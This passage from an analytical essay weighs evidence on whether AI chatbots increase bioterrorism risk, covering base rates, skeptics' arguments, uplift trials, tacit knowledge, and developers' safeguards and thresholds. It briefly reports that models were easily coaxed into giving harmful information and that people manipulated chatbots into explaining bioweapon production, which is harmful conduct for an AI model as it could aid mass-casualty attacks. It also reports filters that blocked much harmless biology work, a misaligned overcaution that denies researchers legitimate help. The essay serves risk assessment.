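at 0.3 percent a year: (1 − 0.003)²⁵ ≈ 0.93

at 1.5 percent a year: (1 − 0.015)²⁵ ≈ 0.69

The quiet record has a probability of 0.93 under the lower rate and 0.69 under the higher one, so it favors the lower rate by a ratio of about 1.35. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable would end up about 57 percent confident in the lower one. A ratio of ten would require about 190 quiet years.

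The record is much stronger evidence against the kind of alarm that Leitenberg was answering. Even odds over five years is about 13 percent a year. A claim of that much risk for an epidemic on this scale would imply only a 3 percent chance of 25 years without one. The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that a catastrophe is imminent, but it is nearly useless for choosing between annual risks of 0.3 and 1.5 percent, the range the AI debate is about.

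The calculation is also generous to the skeptics, because the experts gave the higher rate for a world with more capable AI, and most of the 25 years passed before such AI existed. Even if the annual risk had jumped to 1.5 percent when o3 matched the virologists, the chance of reaching December 2026 without such an epidemic would be above 97 percent.

The past 25 years may include a human-caused epidemic. Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-caused" in their survey covers accidents, including laboratory leaks, as well as attacks. Scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan or from animals at a market, and Bergen takes no position. If it came from the laboratory, the past 25 years contain one such epidemic. The probability of exactly one in 25 years is about 7 percent at the lower rate and 26 percent at the higher, so this single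 disputed event would reverse the evidence, which would then favor the higher rate by nearly four to one. However, a laboratory accident would not be evidence about terrorists, and because the forecasts include accidents, neither rate measures bioterrorism alone.

The 0.3 percent estimate is also too uncertain to rely on heavily. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question, the median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter answered 0.005 percent or less and another quarter answered 1 percent or more, a difference of at least 200 times between informed people. After learning how badly the novices had done, the 65 who answered again lowered their median to 0.2 percent. Righetti notes a warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past shows little about how good the predictions are.

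### Information and ability

Leitenberg's stronger argument was that bioterrorism is hard to carry out, and later skeptics have adapted it to chatbots. *Propaganda or Science*, a pseudonymous essay (1a3orn, 2023), argues that a model is dangerous only if it provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and the lack of that information is what prevents an attack. The essay compares this with the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

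1a3orn then traced the citations on biological weapons in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some powerful models are too dangerous to release for anyone to download. Some of the citations led to statements by Anthropic, which had published its conclusions without the data. Most of the rest depended on one classroom exercise in which students questioned chatbots, and there was no comparison group using only the internet. 1a3orn called the result an "illusion of evidence". This criticism was fair when it appeared, but it concerned GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and researchers have since run experiments with control groups.

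Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the case more fully in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argued that finding information is an early step in a long process, and that no one is harmed until someone makes and releases an agent. They reviewed the published tests, which covered models up to GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found no statistically significant uplift over the internet in any of them. They concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They also wrote that the research was immature and left open what later models might do, which matters more with each new generation of models.

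A more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that assessments of AI overrate written knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining all the stages into one functioning program. This argument is about how much written answers can help, so it depends less on any particular model, and better answers from a chatbot would not refute it.

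The first of two main replies is that convenience matters. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum discussion of 1a3orn's essay, objected that small inconveniences put people off even when the information is public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a complete answer is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The second reply is that models may also be acquiring some of the tacit knowledge. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) treated this as a serious possibility but called the evidence "limited and contested".

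The arithmetic of 1a3orn's second condition is also flawed. 1a3orn supposes that lack of knowledge might be 0.1 percent of the difficulty, in which case a model could remove only 0.1 percent. This adds the obstacles together, but an attacker has to get past all of them, so the chance of success is closer to a product. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past one obstacle and a 1 percent chance of getting past another. The overall chance is 0.1 percent. If AI raises the first figure to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.5 percent, even though the second obstacle is as hard as before. Skeptics can therefore be right that the attacker will almost certainly fail, even if those warning about AI are right that it has multiplied the risk by five. How much the increase matters depends on how many people try.

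### Who would the attacker be?

Mauroni challenges those who worry about AI to "name one" terrorist group that wants to make such a weapon. Leitenberg had complained in 2005 that officials imagined an attacker instead of assessing one. Mauroni also asks why a disturbed loner would attempt something so difficult when he could buy a rifle. For comparison, Bergen cites Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

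Bergen reports related points that terrorism scholars made in 2026. In May, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin wrote that terrorists prefer technologies that are accessible and reliable. In July, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote that terrorists are rarely pioneers but are "often capable adopters". These claims are about terrorists' habits, so they don't go out of date with each new model as the early chatbot tests did. But they may eventually count against the skeptics, because AI systems are becoming accessible and reliable. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that it had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction.

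Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make a person want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Batalis also said that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. That makes it harder to infer from the record that AI would make little difference.

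Some people who worry about AI share part of Mauroni's complaint. He quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. They argue that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and organized groups "dangerously under-examined". Leitenberg's objection to Atlantic Storm was similar.

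Righetti's report tries to answer the question numerically. For individuals and groups of up to five people, it estimates how many have the relevant education, how many of those could do the work, how many would try, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. Multiplying these estimates gives a risk of 0.15 percent a year. The report estimates that the risk would rise to 1.0 percent if AI passed certain thresholds and nobody took precautions. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

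Intent is the weakest of these inputs. Righetti estimates that between 1 and 30 people in 100 million would try in a given year, depending on their training. This is an informed guess because there are so few cases, but he states it openly, so others can dispute it. His 90 percent range for the present risk is 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

Demanding a name for this kind of attacker is also unreasonable, because no threat assessment in 2000 would have listed Bruce Ivins. Mauroni's challenge works best against warnings about organized groups, which intelligence agencies can watch.

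### Who gains from the warnings?

Leitenberg suspected that officials exaggerated the threat to get money, and people have raised similar suspicions about each new biotechnology. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) offers an explanation of why bioethicists predict catastrophic terrorism whenever a new biotechnology emerges. In *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics*, Melin reports the view that people in the debate often have motives for overstating the risk. Melin agrees that some estimates may be too high, but argues that the spread of known viruses should be taken seriously.

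1a3orn directed the charge at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk. It had funded nearly all the papers that the essay found bad, and 1a3orn accused it of paying for research that was "always going to give the same result". Later research counts against this accusation, because it included a less alarming result. Bridget Williams, the first author of the 2025 forecasting study, also helped to write up the survey about the novices, which reported that the models had helped less than expected and that most forecasters had overestimated them.

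Bergen reverses the argument about motives. He thinks the danger from AI feels like reality "rather than politicized hype" because the warnings come from industry leaders instead of politicians. In June 2026, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that some AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. This is the weakest step in Bergen's article. Company leaders know more about their systems than senators do about anthrax, but warning about a product's power also advertises the product, and any resulting rules may burden competitors. Skeptics have interests too. Several of the researchers behind *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* worked at Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models and would have to comply with any new rules. These motives are a reason to check each side's evidence, and both sides have published enough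 to make that possible.

Warnings may also do harm themselves, as Leitenberg believed they had with al-Zawahiri. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher whom 1a3orn quotes, applied this to AI in 2023, arguing that if chatbots make laboratory work look achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. 1a3orn asked why chatbots should create this impression any more than online videos or textbooks do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training, helped by a model, could match or beat experts on computer-based biology tasks. It acknowledges that publishing such a result is an "attention hazard", but argues that hiding the evidence would hold back safeguards.

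This argument fits badly with the rest of the skeptical case. If the work is as hard as Mauroni thinks, publicity will mostly produce more failures like al-Qaida's. Publicity is most dangerous if the warnings are true, so a skeptic who relies on this argument has to concede that AI might make an attack easier.

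## Does AI remove the obstacles that defeated earlier groups?

The main reply to the skeptics is that past failures show what terrorists could do without expert help, which AI may now supply. Epstein argued in 2005 that advances in biotechnology would bring weapons within reach of more people, and the newer argument adds that expert advice has also become easier to get.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, considered the case of Aum Shinrikyo. Aum's chief scientist was a virologist with a doctorate, but he may have misunderstood a basic point outside his specialty, and he failed at one procedure even with written instructions. A search engine would not have revealed either problem, but a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and raise points the user did not know to ask about.

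The history only partly supports this. According to Leitenberg, Aum never had the organism that produces botulinum toxin, so a better explanation of the toxin would not have been enough. Al-Qaida's microbiologist was unwilling to do the work, a problem that advice doesn't solve. Sandbrink acknowledged that Aum also failed for other reasons, and called many of the risks in the article speculative.

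### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sandbrink's more lasting contribution was to apply an existing classification of tacit knowledge to AI. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as skill in handling laboratory instruments. "Weak" tacit knowledge is know-how that people could put into words but nobody has properly written down, such as the small adjustments an experienced scientist makes to a published method. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several specialties, so a team may have it when no single member does.

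Sandbrink expected AI assistants to do little to reduce the need for manual skill, but to lower the barriers posed by unwritten know-how and teamwork. A model trained on papers and discussion forums from many fields can pass on practical tips that manuals leave out, and can supply some of the expertise of missing colleagues. In the longer run, laboratory robots might reduce the need for manual skill too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an AI-run robotic system that did some routine laboratory work about as well as people do. A terrorist group would still need access to such a system.

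Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also argue that a language model can put into words the "elements of success" that technical projects share, such as acquiring materials. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they also objected that existing tests overlook the help AI gives to people who are already skilled.

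Skeptics had answered this before the paper appeared. Peppin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had a detailed model, or data, connecting access to information with eventual harm. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues do not fill that gap, because nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. The Norwegian case is also weak evidence, because successful bombers become case studies while the many who gave up leave no record. Making explosives is chemistry, whereas Leitenberg's cases suggest that even people with degrees have had trouble working with living organisms.

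Still, Brent and McKelvey are right that people can invoke "tacit knowledge" too readily. Know-how that can be written down is a barrier only until someone writes it down. Experiments with people are needed to determine how much of it can be.

### Tests of written plans

The early experiments compared plans on paper. RAND (2024) had people playing attackers plan biological attacks with or without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. RAND concluded that the models' worrying answers generally repeated what was already on the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people's answers about creating biological threats and found a mild uplift from GPT-4, which, according to Chan and colleagues, was not statistically significant. Neither result shows that the effect was zero. RAND wanted a more sensitive test, with more models, more researchers and less variation from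 irrelevant factors.

The results changed with the models of 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. The groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold gain for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.

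That number compares grades, so it does not mean the plans were two and a half times as likely to work. Trials like this had also been very small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* mentions earlier uplift studies with 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic responded by releasing Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, including automatic filters that check both questions and answers for a narrow class of dangerous material. The company described this as a precaution, because it had not shown that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon but could no longer confidently rule it out. Leitenberg wanted the burden of proof to run the other way, with officials showing that a threat existed before they spent money on it. Acting without that proof is easier to defend for a filter than for a $7.5 billion budget, though a filter also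 inconveniences biologists with harmless questions.

A later virology trial supports the same conclusion. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document a company publishes on a new model's abilities and risks), reports that the control group's plans scored 0.27 on average, while those of people using a version of Claude Mythos Preview that could carry out tasks itself scored 0.68. The Mythos Preview group's plans still contained an average of 4.3 errors that graders considered critical, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model.

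The largest reported gain comes from work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

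### Tests in the laboratory

A better plan doesn't necessarily lead to better laboratory work. A grader marks a plan once, as a document, and a model can write most of it. In the laboratory, a person has to carry out each stage, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. A novice may not recognize a bad answer from a chatbot or know what to ask next. Physical skill matters too, and it improves with practice, which text can't replace.

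In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people did fairly basic work. It found no sign that AI helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that AI helps. If novices can manage with a search engine, the risk was already higher than skeptics believed, and AI can add less to it.

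In December 2025, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory published another pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with o1 completed the work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without.

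With ten people, such gaps are very weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap in AI's favor at least as large as the final one about half the time, and at least as large as the first-attempt one about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study doesn't measure what people can do on their own. The study's observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which the team tried while designing the study, repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model did better, but its long answers slowed people down.

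The best evidence is the trial whose outcome Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus. The models ran without their safety filters. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

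Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculated afterward that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

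The trial is more informative in absolute terms than the ratio suggests. The rate was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, had made two risk estimates. The higher one applied only if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with technical bachelor's degrees to make a virus and also helped with satisfactory attack plans. A 10-point increase lies outside the trial's interval, so the laboratory half of that condition was probably not met for these beginners, using these models, in eight weeks of work.

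There were signs of a smaller benefit. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. If the trial had run longer, some of them might have succeeded, or they might have got stuck a little later.

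Over the eight weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which fits Sandbrink's prediction about bodily skill, since video can demonstrate physical technique better than text. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

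*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a fourfold gain, while Hong and colleagues found hardly any. The two studies used many of the same models, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap. The tasks and the participants differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. But the most natural explanation, and the one the skeptics would give, is that answering questions about biology is a different skill from doing it.

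### Trained users and newer models

Hong and colleagues tested novices, whereas Aum and al-Qaida had recruited people with scientific degrees. Those recruits may have lacked knowledge just outside their own fields, and Chan and colleagues expect AI to help fill such gaps. They also suggest that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

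On a test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model in the original study answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists working within their own specialties answered 22.1 percent correctly. Because the model was still wrong more than half the time, it is probably more useful to someone with the judgment to spot its bad answers. This is only a plausible inference, because none of these laboratory experiments measured how much AI helps a trained person, which is the comparison most relevant to Aum.

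The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting where one participant complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 used models from the previous summer, which as of December are well behind the best. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A skeptic who cites the trial in a debate about today's models is assuming that the gap between knowing how to do the work and being able to do it is still as wide. That may be true, because better text doesn't improve anyone's manual skill, but the trial can't show it.

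Anthropic's recent system cards include some evidence about experts, based on two thresholds. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and that it conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It judged that the model had not passed CB-2, citing poor strategic judgment, weak new ideas and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

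The card for Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, gives the same conclusion about CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. For one scenario, graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even for expert users, then, feasibility has not improved as much as speed.

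Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards closely, agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair because a threshold without a number leaves the company to decide afterward what its results mean. Leitenberg made much the same objection to officials who announced a threat without showing their assessment.

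### Safeguards and misuse

OpenAI took a similar position on known threats in its "on the cusp" warning. In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a program to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Besides using filters, the company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, collects intelligence on threats and guards against theft of the model. With these measures in place, Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible".

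Anthropic's filters had been stopping a good deal of harmless work. In August 2026 the company reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, while continuing to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). But the number of blocks is a poor measure of how well a filter stops dangerous users, because they make up a tiny share of the traffic.

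There is reason to doubt that safeguards worked well in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses out of the models. They were answering test questions rather than planning attacks, so the figure overstates how easily a real attacker would get dangerous help, but it doesn't suggest a strong barrier. And as Sandbrink pointed out, once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, others can remove its safeguards.

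Sandbrink therefore put more weight on a safeguard outside AI, having companies that make synthetic DNA screen every order and customer. Screening makes it harder to obtain a dangerous organism, the stage where Aum and al-Qaida both failed, and it works the same way however good the buyer's advice was. That stage has been getting easier for reasons unrelated to chatbots, since synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard equipment easier to buy. Hong and colleagues did not test it, because they supplied the laboratory and the materials.

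There is much less public evidence of AI misuse than of AI's abilities. In August 2026, Axios mentioned reports that people had manipulated chatbots into explaining how to make deadly biological weapons. Those reports show that safeguards can fail, but not that anyone tried to build a weapon or that the explanations would have worked. Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members are better evidence of what terrorists do with AI, and the interviewees described only conventional uses.
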